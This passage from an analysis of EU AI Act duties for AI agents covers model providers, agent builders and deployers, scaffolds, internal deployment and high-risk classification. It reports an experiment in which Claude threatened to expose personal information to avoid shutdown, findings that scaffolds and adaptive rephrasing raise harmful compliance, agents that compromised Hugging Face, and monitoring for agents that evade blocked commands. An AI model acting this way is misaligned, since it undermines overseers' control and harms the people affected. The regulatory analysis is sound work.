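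Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe, so a more active agent built on the same model might do much worse.

Replacing a neutral description of the model's role in the system prompt with explicit safety reminders also lowered the rate, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. B writes the system prompt for its agent, so A can't know from its own tests which of these cases B's agent will resemble.

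All five models are open-weight and well below the frontier, and the scaffold had no memory or planning. Part of the gap may also come from differences in wording, because the chat prompts didn't mention tools while the others asked for specific ones.

Some of it may come from how evaluators count refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite the harm in a request from those that cite only a lack of the necessary tools. A model that declines to change a student's grade because it has no access to the school's records might change the grade if it had access. Gupta and colleagues count any response that declines the request as a refusal, so their chat figures may include some refusals that cite only missing tools.

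Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without five scaffolds for scientific work. They made each request three times and measured the share that drew at least one harmful answer. For plain requests to GPT-5.2, that share rose from 2% without a scaffold to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. Another scaffold, STELLA, did not increase the share for any of the four models.

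The most recent model, GPT-6 Luna, gave no more harmful answers to plain requests in any of the five scaffolds than it did without one. The scaffolds did raise the rate when the testers used an adaptive method that kept rephrasing the requests, so its refusals were less robust than the results for plain requests suggest. The sample is small enough that one request changes the rate by two percentage points, and the answers were judged by GPT-5.5, not by chemists. Lee and colleagues also didn't separate the possible causes, such as the scaffold's instructions, tools or repeated calls to the model.

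### When one evaluation can stand in for many systems

One strong evaluation can cover many systems if A wants to know the most anyone could do with its model. The evaluation would need a scaffold at least as good as those on the market, A's own memory features switched on, and a budget at which the score has stopped rising. If the model still can't complete a break-in, most agents built on it probably can't either, because their makers want them to be cheap and fast. METR's result supports this, since even commercial agents tuned to their own models didn't clearly beat two general scaffolds.

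A success shows that the capability exists, whatever scaffold A used, and A has to deal with the risk even if B's agent would never use that capability. A failure is harder to interpret. If A stopped each of its twenty break-in attempts at 2.5 million tokens, the results reveal little about what an attacker who allows 50 million could do. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether models can still solve harder tasks when given more tokens. Until such standards exist, the AI Office could ask A for the whole curve of results against tokens instead of a single score.

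The approach works less well for specialised skills. Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that a company that knows its field can get more out of a model than a general scaffold does, and the best scaffold for one model may work poorly with another. For a risk as serious as an attack on an electricity network, A should use at least one scaffold built for that kind of attack.

Behaviour is the hardest case because no scaffold gives an upper limit on how often a model does something it should refuse, whereas testing with a strong scaffold gives a rough upper limit on the model's abilities with weaker ones. DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 far more likely to comply with requests it should refuse and STELLA didn't, a difference that a test of abilities could not have predicted. Benchmark scores don't show such differences either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent that gives up and one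 that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero.

A can still improve on a chat test by giving the model tools, trying several common scaffolds with and without safety instructions, and reporting the worst result along with the average. That would be a reasonable way to assess refusals as a safeguard against systemic risks such as cyber offence, but it would not establish how B's agent behaves on C's servers, which also depends on B's instructions and tools. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the software that coordinates them changes, but in B's agent A controls only the model.

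## When one company provides both the model and the agent

When Company A sells its own agent, it controls the scaffold, the tools and the default permissions as well as the model. OpenAI does this with Codex and ChatGPT's agent functions, and Anthropic does it with Claude Code. Suppose A offers a similar agent, with a browser and a command line, to any paying subscriber. A can't claim that it doesn't know how this agent works, as it could with Company B's agent.

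### One company with two sets of duties

Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. The obligations for models then apply in addition to those for systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restate this rule and include a website chatbot and a mobile app in an app store among their examples of placing a model on the market.

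The rule matters most for a company that sells only finished products. Without it, the company could argue that it had never supplied a model, because its customers never receive the weights or an API key. The rule also affects A's deadlines, because "placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time. If A launches its agent in March and opens its API in September, the model has been on the market since March. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office should have the Model Report by the March launch. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report.

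The definition of "downstream provider" includes companies that integrate their own models, so it covers a company that provides both the model and the agent. In theory, the company owes itself documentation under Article 53 and could complain about itself to the AI Office under Article 89. The definition also confirms that the company can't treat the agent as just a feature of its model and ignore the rules for systems.

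If A also sells access to the model, its agent competes with B's. A's product team knows how the model learned to use tools and which scaffold suits it. B has only the documentation that A is required to give it, which may contain much less information.

### What the system rules add

A general-purpose agent that isn't high-risk is subject mainly to the prohibitions in Article 5, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, and the transparency duties in Article 50. Article 50 requires A to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A also has to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions.

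Little in these rules covers what an agent does with a command line. The ban on harmful manipulation gives A a reason to test for manipulation, but it doesn't specify tests or require A to report results. The table shows how the two sets of duties apply to four things A's agent might do.

| What A's agent might do | Article 55 | System rules |
|---|---|---|
| Break into company networks for criminals | A must assess, test for and reduce the risk | No specific duty |
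| Delete a customer's database by mistake | No duty to test, since weaker models make the same mistake | No specific duty |
| Manipulate users into harmful decisions | A must assess the risk where it is systemic | Prohibited |
| Write to a customer's supplier without revealing that it is an AI | Not a systemic risk in itself | Probably a breach of Article 50 |

So most of the testing that the Act requires for A's agent falls under Article 55 and concerns only systemic risks. A has no duty to test whether the agent deletes databases by mistake. A's limited knowledge of the product can explain this gap when B builds the agent, but here A wrote every part of it. A will probably test for the mistake anyway, because customers don't want to lose their databases, but it doesn't have to show anyone the results.

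If A advertises its agent for a high-risk use, such as controlling an electricity network, it will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027, including those on human oversight and robustness. These requirements do not apply to a general-purpose agent with no such stated purpose. In principle, the AI Office supervises A as the provider of both the model and the agent.

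### What the Code adds for a provider's own agent

The Code's testing requirements are easier to apply to A's agent than to B's. Under Appendix 3.2, A's testing has to match the expected use of its model, including planned integrations, and A's own agent is the clearest example of one. A therefore needs to test the model with the agent's tools and a scaffold equivalent to the agent's. For dangerous capabilities, a strong general scaffold may work just as well, since Codex and Claude Code didn't clearly outperform METR's general scaffolds. For behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request, the agent that customers use is a much better test.

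Under Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, a signatory that provides or deploys AI systems containing its own model, as A does, must monitor the model as part of those systems. For A, this would include watching whether the agent tries to get around blocked commands or uses credentials that a customer gave it for another purpose.

A can do this monitoring better than anyone else. Measure 3.5's examples include monitoring model features that third parties can't see, such as hidden reasoning. B sees the commands that A's model proposes but may never see the reasoning behind them. Even A's monitoring has limits, because some customers may have insisted that it delete their data immediately. Measure 3.5 also requires monitoring only for systemic risks, not for general quality.

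Measure 3.5 also requires A to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Under the Code, models with different tool access are different versions, so the version most capable of cyberattacks may well be the one inside A's agent. An evaluator given only plain API access could reasonably ask for the agent's tools too.

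Measure 10.1 requires A to keep a detailed description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, including how the software components feed into each other, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The description only has to cover what A is aware of, which may leave gaps for B's agent but hardly any for A's own. The AI Office could compare the description with the test set-up in the Model Report and find out, for example, that A tested its agent with an approval step and sold it without one.

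A must keep the description up to date and retain the documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Coding agents can change every week, so keeping the description current takes work. The Code doesn't specify whether A must keep every outdated version. If A kept only the latest one, the AI Office might be unable to reconstruct how the agent worked when something went wrong.

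It isn't always clear how quickly A has to update the Model Report when it changes the agent. A must finish the new assessment before releasing a "deliberate change to a model". A new tool for the agent probably qualifies, but better memory in the scaffold might change only the model's integration. A would then have a reasonable time to update the report after becoming aware of the change. That would be strange for a change that A planned and wrote itself, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much memory features can matter.

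### An agent that only A's employees use

Now suppose that A trains a new systemic-risk model and doesn't sell it. A connects the model to a command line, its code repositories and its computing clusters, and lets its engineers use the resulting agent for their daily work. The agent has no customers and may never become a product.

Recital 97 exempts some internal use. The obligations for models don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The exception would cover an agent that tidies up A's meeting notes, but not one that keeps A's API running, because customers depend on the API, or one that ranks job applicants, because the ranking affects their rights. The European Commission accordingly lists both kinds of internal use among its examples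 of placing a model on the market.

The exception doesn't extend to systemic-risk models, which under Recital 97 should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potentially significant negative effects. This makes sense. An exception for internal use rests on the assumption that a model poses little risk to outsiders who never encounter it, but a model that is good at breaking into networks can harm them from A's own servers.

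The strongest models are often available only inside the company that built them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an unreviewed preprint written for the Cambridge Commentary. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, is particularly interested in the use of AI to design and train its successors, which a company can do without any customers.

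### Models that are not yet on the market

The sentence about systemic-risk models would settle the matter if it were in an article, but it is in a recital, and recitals can't override the articles. A's lawyers would therefore start with Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose AI models it mentions only placing on the market. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so A's internal agent may well fall under the system rules. But those rules require very little of an agent that isn't high-risk, and Article 55 applies only if the model is on the market.

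Pistillo offers two ways to close this gap. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act's definition refers to supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", and in the EU's deforestation regulation that phrase includes use in a company's own business. On this reading, a model that A's engineers use at work is on the market. Pistillo has doubts because this interpretation stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

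Pistillo finds the other way more persuasive. It relies on the rule for first-party agents. An internal model needs tools and permissions to be useful, so A will almost always build it into a system. Once A puts that system into service, even just for its own staff, the model counts as placed on the market under recital 97. He adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weak models and leave out the most capable ones.

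One objection to this argument is that if every internal system put its model on the market, the exception for purely internal processes would protect only bare models, which hardly anyone uses. But the recital makes sense, with no redundant parts, if its sentences are read in order. Building a model into a system that A puts into service places the model on the market, the exception then lifts the obligations for harmless internal processes, and the last sentence restores them for systemic-risk models. This reading still relies on a recital to explain what "placing on the market" means in Article 2, which is a normal use of recitals, but a court could decide that the article's wording doesn't support that meaning.

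#### Research and development

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) causes a further problem because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The obvious case is a model that A's researchers are still working on. But an agent that writes training code for A's next model is also literally used for research and development, so A could claim the exclusion for the use that worries Pistillo most.

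The exclusion is better read as covering work on a model, not work done by it. Recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and A's agent goes beyond that purpose as soon as it also handles invoices or repairs servers. Article 2(8) supports this reading. It exempts research, testing and development concerning a system or model before release or first use, and Pistillo reads it as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. A is testing the agent when an engineer tries it on old software faults to see how well it does, but A is using the agent if it has been fixing live code for three months.

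Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a company developed and put into service specifically and solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify because its developer built it for many purposes. Under recital 25, other AI systems used for research remain subject to the Act. The recital also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research.

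The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas research to develop a product can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific, and using an agent to make A's chips train models faster would be product-oriented. The analogy is only a rough guide because, as Pistillo notes, some scientific research is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and it can be hard to tell whether a new training method is science or product development until a company has used it.

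Even a sensible line between testing and use leaves a gap, because a test can do damage outside the company. For example, the agents that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation.

#### Location and timing

Where A is based and where it uses the agent may matter more than any of this. Suppose A is an American company and only its engineers in California use the agent. A then hasn't put the system into service in the Union, so recital 97 gives no clear reason to treat the model as placed on the Union market. If A sends the agent's research results to colleagues in Paris, the system rules may apply under Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. That provision doesn't mention models, so it doesn't make Article 55 apply. If the engineers in Paris use the agent themselves, the case for applying Article 55 is much stronger.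 Pistillo thinks it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

The European Commission counts A's later versions of a model it already sells as the same model, which narrows the dispute. If A trains such a model further and gives the improved version only to its own staff, Article 55 applies because the model is already on the market. If A instead starts again with a new pre-training run, the result is a new model that isn't on the market yet, even though the internal agent built on it could be equally dangerous.

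The Act's notification duty is one clear sign that it covers models before their release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, which the Commission says can be before training starts. This duty would be hard to explain if unreleased models were outside the AI Office's remit. But the Commission's instructions for the first months of the regime refer to models trained "with a view to placing" them on the market, and a company that plans to keep its model to itself could try to rely on those words.

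The Code covers internal use more explicitly than the Act does. Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk.

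The Code's timetable still depends on when a signatory places the model on the market. If Pistillo's argument from recital 97 is right, A does so when it gives the agent to its engineers in Paris, so it would need to finish the full assessment before they start work. If the argument is wrong, A should still run lighter evaluations during development, but no Model Report is due until A decides to sell the model.

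California has avoided much of this difficulty. Pistillo notes that its Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The Commission could state its view on the internal use of systemic-risk models when it next revises its guidelines, but a provider could challenge that view before the Court of Justice.

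## When another company builds the agent and a third uses it

When Company B builds the agent and Company C uses it, no company controls the whole product. The Act gives A, B and C separate duties and requires A and B to pass some information down the chain. The total amount of testing required depends mainly on whether B's agent is high-risk.

### What A must tell B

A has to write documentation for companies that intend to integrate its model, keep that documentation up to date and make it available to them. B only has to intend to integrate the model, so it can ask for the documentation before choosing A as a supplier. According to *Article 53*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended provision, the documentation must give B a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable B to meet its own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least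 the items listed in Annex XII.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires A to describe the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the methods of distribution. A must also provide technical details, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the data A used for training and testing, and the tools or infrastructure B needs to integrate the model.

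For an agent, the most useful item is point 1(d), which covers how the model interacts, or can be used to interact, with external hardware or software. B would learn from it how the model requests a command and how the scaffold should return the result. But A could fulfil it with a page of instructions for connecting tools, without reporting what the model did with a command line in A's tests.

Annex XII doesn't cover evaluation results, the scaffold that A used in its tests, or incidents at other customers. Under Article 53(1)(a), the evaluation results belong in separate technical documentation, which A gives to the AI Office and national authorities on request. B has no right to see that documentation.

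Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows why B might want more information. Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal emails and a broad goal. When the agent learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. B would want to know about such a result before connecting an agent to C's email. Anthropic published the result, but Annex XII does not expressly require providers to tell integrators about results like this.

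B can argue that A has to disclose more than the annex lists, because the annex is only a minimum and B can't understand the model's limitations without knowing how it misbehaves. A would probably reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets and that a general warning is enough. B's argument seems stronger for serious findings, which A can usually summarise without revealing its test methods. It is much weaker for the full results, which could also help attackers. If A refuses, B can complain to the Commission.

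B has a stronger claim if its agent is high-risk. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with every company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus amended Article 25(4), and the version in the European Commission's *Article 25* expressly covers AI models. B could use the agreement to obtain test results, advance notice of model updates, or a test account.

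How much B gets will still depend on its bargaining power. The AI Office's voluntary model contract terms may help, but the provision on them refers to suppliers of tools, services, components and processes and does not mention models. A could argue that the terms were never meant for it, although a model is surely a component of an agent in the ordinary sense of the word.

Neither Article 25 nor Article 53 requires B to tell A what it has built or how the model behaves inside it, so A has to rely on its contracts and monitoring. C isn't entitled to A's documentation, because Article 53(1)(b) gives that right only to providers of AI systems.

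### Why a scaffold does not make B a model provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines for model providers, a company that adds a powerful scaffold to A's model doesn't take over any of A's duties. As with B's fine-tuning adapter, the company would have to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission measures mainly by the one-third criterion for training compute. Adding a scaffold, a prompt or a command line leaves the model itself unchanged. It also uses no training compute, so it doesn't count toward this criterion, however much it improves the results. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, memory features outside the model raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points.

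Suppose A trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations. B would cross the threshold only by using more than 2 × 10^25 operations for further training, twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If B doesn't know A's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Not knowing A's figure would therefore make B's threshold six times lower, and Annex XII doesn't require A to disclose its training compute. An integrator that only wants a better maintenance agent will stay far below both thresholds.

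The Commission justifies the criterion by saying that A cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the model's systemic risk. An unusual scaffold could surprise A too, but A can test its model with strong scaffolds of its own. It can't test a model that someone else has yet to retrain. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", so the criterion may change.

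If B crossed the threshold with a systemic-risk model, it would have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. Its documentation under Article 53 would have to cover only the modification. When B fine-tunes the model through A's API, B may not count as the one modifying it. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

#### Models that A has kept out of the EU

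B can become a model provider without training anything if A has excluded the EU market. Suppose A supplies its model only outside the Union, and B, a Canadian company, builds an agent on it in Canada and sells the agent to C in Europe. The Commission considers the model to be on the Union market as soon as B's agent is. A normally remains the model's provider, but if A has excluded the distribution and use of its model in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in systems intended for the Union, B becomes the provider.

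B would then be responsible for the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training content for a model that it didn't train. If the model presents systemic risk, B would also have to evaluate it under Article 55, perhaps with only API access. B could hardly summarise training data it has never seen. The rule is fair to A, which shouldn't have to meet obligations for a market it has tried to avoid, but it gives B a strong reason to choose another model.

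The guidelines don't explain what counts as clear and unequivocal. One sentence in a licence would be unconvincing if A's sales staff were helping customers launch products in Europe. The rule also applies to models that A first supplied outside the Union, so A probably can't use it to shift responsibility to B while selling the same model to other companies in Paris.

### When B's agent is high-risk

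Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party check under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Annex III entry relevant to C covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

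Selling an agent to an electricity company does not automatically make it high-risk. An agent that repairs C's customer website is not a safety component of the network. An agent that maintains the software for disconnecting overloaded lines might be one, and an agent that decides when to disconnect them almost certainly is. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues associate agents that write and deploy software mainly with the transparency duties of Article 50 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. They do not list them as high-risk by default.

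The classification depends on the agent's intended purpose, meaning the use B specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. B therefore has considerable control over its obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit that control. If B presents its agent as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help B if its advertising showed the agent running a control room.

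So to avoid the high-risk rules, B has to describe the limits clearly and coherently in all its materials. It could state that the agent is for office and billing systems, and leave grid control out of its customer stories. On the Commission's draft view, even a general-purpose agent that A sells directly could be high-risk unless A limits its use in the same way. That view is open to challenge, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and failing to exclude a use doesn't obviously specify it. The draft isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

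Splitting the work among several agents would not necessarily let B avoid the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends its approach to connected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If one of B's agents diagnoses a fault in the grid and another disconnects the line, B can't expect to avoid the rules by describing each agent as a harmless assistant.

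Lawyers have read the draft differently. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category expansively. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft interprets part of the test for regulated products broadly. It also suggests that the exception in Article 6(3), for Annex III systems that don't pose a significant risk, may be narrower than many providers expect. These readings are compatible, since the Commission can keep the list of uses short and still be strict about exceptions. B would need some care in relying on the exception.

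### B's duties in either case

If the agent is high-risk, Article 16 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*) requires B to make sure it meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. These include continuous risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the agent's life. B also has to put the agent through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. Unlike Article 55, these requirements cover damage that stays within C's own network, so B has to consider, for example, whether its agent might delete C's database.

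It is not obvious how to apply Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements to an agent. B must declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agent tasks have no single correct answer. B can count how many software faults its agent fixes, but an accuracy figure would not capture the agent's judgement about whether to restart a server now or wait until the night shift. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness a better fit, though hard to achieve in practice. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors in the system or its environment, including those caused by interaction with people and other systems. B could use backups or a fail-safe plan to achieve this.

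Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Drift might occur if the agent's memory fills up with its own shortcuts. If B can't tell whether the agent that C uses in June still behaves like the one B tested in January, B's test results prove little. B could avoid the problem by limiting the memory, resetting it regularly or recording every change, but this might make the agent less useful.

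European standards should eventually give B methods to test for such things. The paper gives the end of 2026 as the target for completing them. It quotes the non-profit The Future Society, which wrote in 2025, when the standards were unfinished, that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The paper describes the drafts more favourably, and notes that the cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk.

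If the agent isn't high-risk, the Act requires B to test very little. As with an agent that A sells itself, the main rules are the prohibitions and the transparency duties of Article 50. DLA Piper (2026) lists AI agents among the systems that interact directly with people. A breach of Article 50, such as a missing notice, can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard, with lower limits for small companies. The Act sets no penalty for selling an agent that isn't high-risk without testing it, even if it has administrator rights.

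B's duties would be lighter still if it released the agent under a free and open-source licence. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(12) exempts such systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50.

### What C must do as deployer

If the agent is high-risk, C has duties of its own from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires C to:

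- use the agent according to B's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as C controls it;
- monitor the agent, and if normal use may present a risk, inform B and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use;
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as C controls them;
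- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the agent in the workplace.

C has to monitor the agent, but Article 26 doesn't require it to test the agent on its own network before use. Much depends on B's instructions. If B requires a person to approve every change to a live server, C breaks the rules when it lets the agent run unattended overnight. If B's instructions don't mention approval, C must still assign competent people to oversee the agent, but it can organise their work largely as it likes. The duty to keep logs is similarly weak, because B may store the logs on its own servers, outside C's control.

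If the agent isn't high-risk, Article 26 doesn't apply. Article 50 gives deployers two duties. One covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and the other covers the disclosure of deepfakes and certain published texts. A maintenance agent will rarely do any of these, so C could give it access to a hundred servers without having to test it under the Act. Other laws may fill part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues discuss several, including the NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for important organisations and would probably cover an electricity network operator.

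#### When C becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), C also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose B sells its agent for maintaining office software and clearly excludes grid control, but C lets the agent decide when to disconnect parts of the grid. This use makes the agent a safety component, so C becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet the requirements that would otherwise apply to B. C needs a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for an agent it didn't design.

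C needs help from B for this, and Article 25(2) requires B to give it. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, B has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access, including for testing. But B has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. B has good reason to specify this, because the same statement also keeps its agent out of the high-risk category.

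C might then turn to Article 25(4), which requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, since B supplies an AI system and A supplies the model inside it. But a court would probably not read Article 25(4) as obliging B to help, because the exemption in Article 25(2) would then have little effect. A's position is less clear because the exemption covers only the provider of the original system. Article 53 may not help C either, since A owes its documentation to companies that intend to integrate the model, and it was B that integrated it.

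That may be the right result when C has deliberately ignored a clear warning. It's harsher when the change is gradual. C might first let the agent read alarms, then recommend a response, and finally carry out the response when nobody answers within a minute. At some point the agent's purpose has changed, but C's engineers may not notice when. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that will explain these cases. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, says the AI Office is also working on guidance about substantial modification. That guidance will be important for agents because B and C will change them constantly.

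### Open weights and A's view of use

If A publishes its model's weights, B can download them and run the agent on its own servers or on C's. A receives none of the agent's requests, so it can't log them, notice that the model is probing C's network, or cut B off. It may never learn that B exists. A has to learn how the model is used from public forums, software repositories and whatever users choose to report. Tests before release therefore matter more, because A can't withdraw the weights afterwards. B can also retrain the model, and perhaps remove its safeguards, without telling A.

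Publishing the weights doesn't release A from all its duties to B. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they present systemic risk, so A may owe B no documentation under Article 53, and B would then have to work with what A has published. But Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A and B would therefore need a written agreement for a high-risk agent, even if B downloaded the model anonymously. A might treat its licence as the agreement, but a standard licence is unlikely to promise the technical help that Article 25(4) calls for.

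### Who must test what

The table shows who has to test the agent in December 2027, when the high-risk duties for Annex III uses apply, assuming that A's model presents systemic risk and that B's agent falls under the new rules.

| What needs testing | High-risk agent | Agent that isn't high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's systemic risks, including with foreseeable tools | A | A |
| The finished agent, with B's scaffold and prompts | B | Nobody |
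| Tools that B rents from other firms | B, with the help promised in written agreements | Nobody |
| The agent after A updates the model | A for systemic risks, B for the high-risk requirements | A, for systemic risks only |
| The agent with C's actual servers and permissions | Nobody specifically; B must consider the intended conditions and C must monitor | Nobody |
| The agent after C gives it a new, high-risk purpose | C, as the new provider | Not applicable, because the agent is now high-risk |

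The largest gap is in the last column. A has to test whether its model could help criminals attack an electricity network, but nobody has to test whether B's agent can damage C's network by accident. C probably assumes that B has tested the agent, and B may assume that A has tested the model for everything that matters.

No one has a clear duty to test even a high-risk agent in the place where it will work. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests why this matters. Anthropic let Claude run a small vending business in its own offices, where the agent performed much better after some improvements. When the same system moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is a single anecdote with small losses, and the journalists may have tried harder than Anthropic's staff to trick the agent.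 But C's engineers will also use B's agent in ways that B's testers didn't.

### Too many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that no company sees all the risks or is fully responsible for them. They accept that the Act recognises the problem in principle by giving each role its own duties. But they object that it expects companies like B and C to manage risks based on assurances from further up the chain, which fails when the assurances are too general or arrive too late. They also point to the United States, where software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it.

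If the agent is high-risk, B must guarantee that it performs consistently, but the model, which affects performance most, belongs to A. If A updates the model, B's test results may be out of date within a day, and B may learn of the update only because the agent starts behaving differently. An agreement that A will give advance notice would solve much of this problem, which suggests that the Act's approach can work where B has enough leverage to get such an agreement.

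The proposed remedies would burden different parties. In the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet presented The Future Society's 2025 report on agents, which he wrote with Amin Oueslati. The report finds responsibilities along the whole value chain but puts particular responsibility on model providers because of their expertise and resources. This works for capabilities and refusals, but not for C's permissions, which A can't see. The report isn't independent support for Gardhouse and colleagues, because Oueslati is one of those colleagues and Gardhouse also works for The Future Society.

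Gardhouse and colleagues would first have the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. That could reveal a pattern across many agents, such as the same failure at thirty integrators of one model. But it would do little to help C when its own agent fails. To deal with such a failure, they argue, companies like B and C need the technical means to monitor agents and override their actions. In *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), the computing association ACM similarly reports that its European policy committee wants oversight of agents to become continuous and dynamic.

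Nannini and colleagues offer more practical advice for B. They argue that B's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also want limits on the agent's privileges to be enforced outside the generative model. For example, denying the agent's account access to the billing server works even if the model ignores a prompt telling it to stay out. B and C can set such limits without any information from A, and the limits would reduce the damage from many failures that A's tests would never find. The Act doesn't require them for ordinary agents, though C's own security staff may insist on them.

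#### The case against more duties

There are good arguments against a duty to test every agent. Most agents book meetings or sort invoices, and a test report for each would cost small companies a lot and prevent little harm. The legislators deliberately kept the high-risk category narrow, and according to William Fry the Commission regards classification as proportionate, targeted and safety-based. Agents also change so often that a test before sale would soon be out of date, and a new test after every change could make small improvements too expensive to release.

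Overlapping duties can also make responsibility less clear. If A, B and C all had to test for the same failure, each might do a little and hold the others responsible for the rest. It is also more efficient to deal with some risks once, in the model, than at every level. B already has reasons to test, because its customers can leave, sue or demand contractual guarantees. C, as the operator of an electricity network, can ask for more than most customers.

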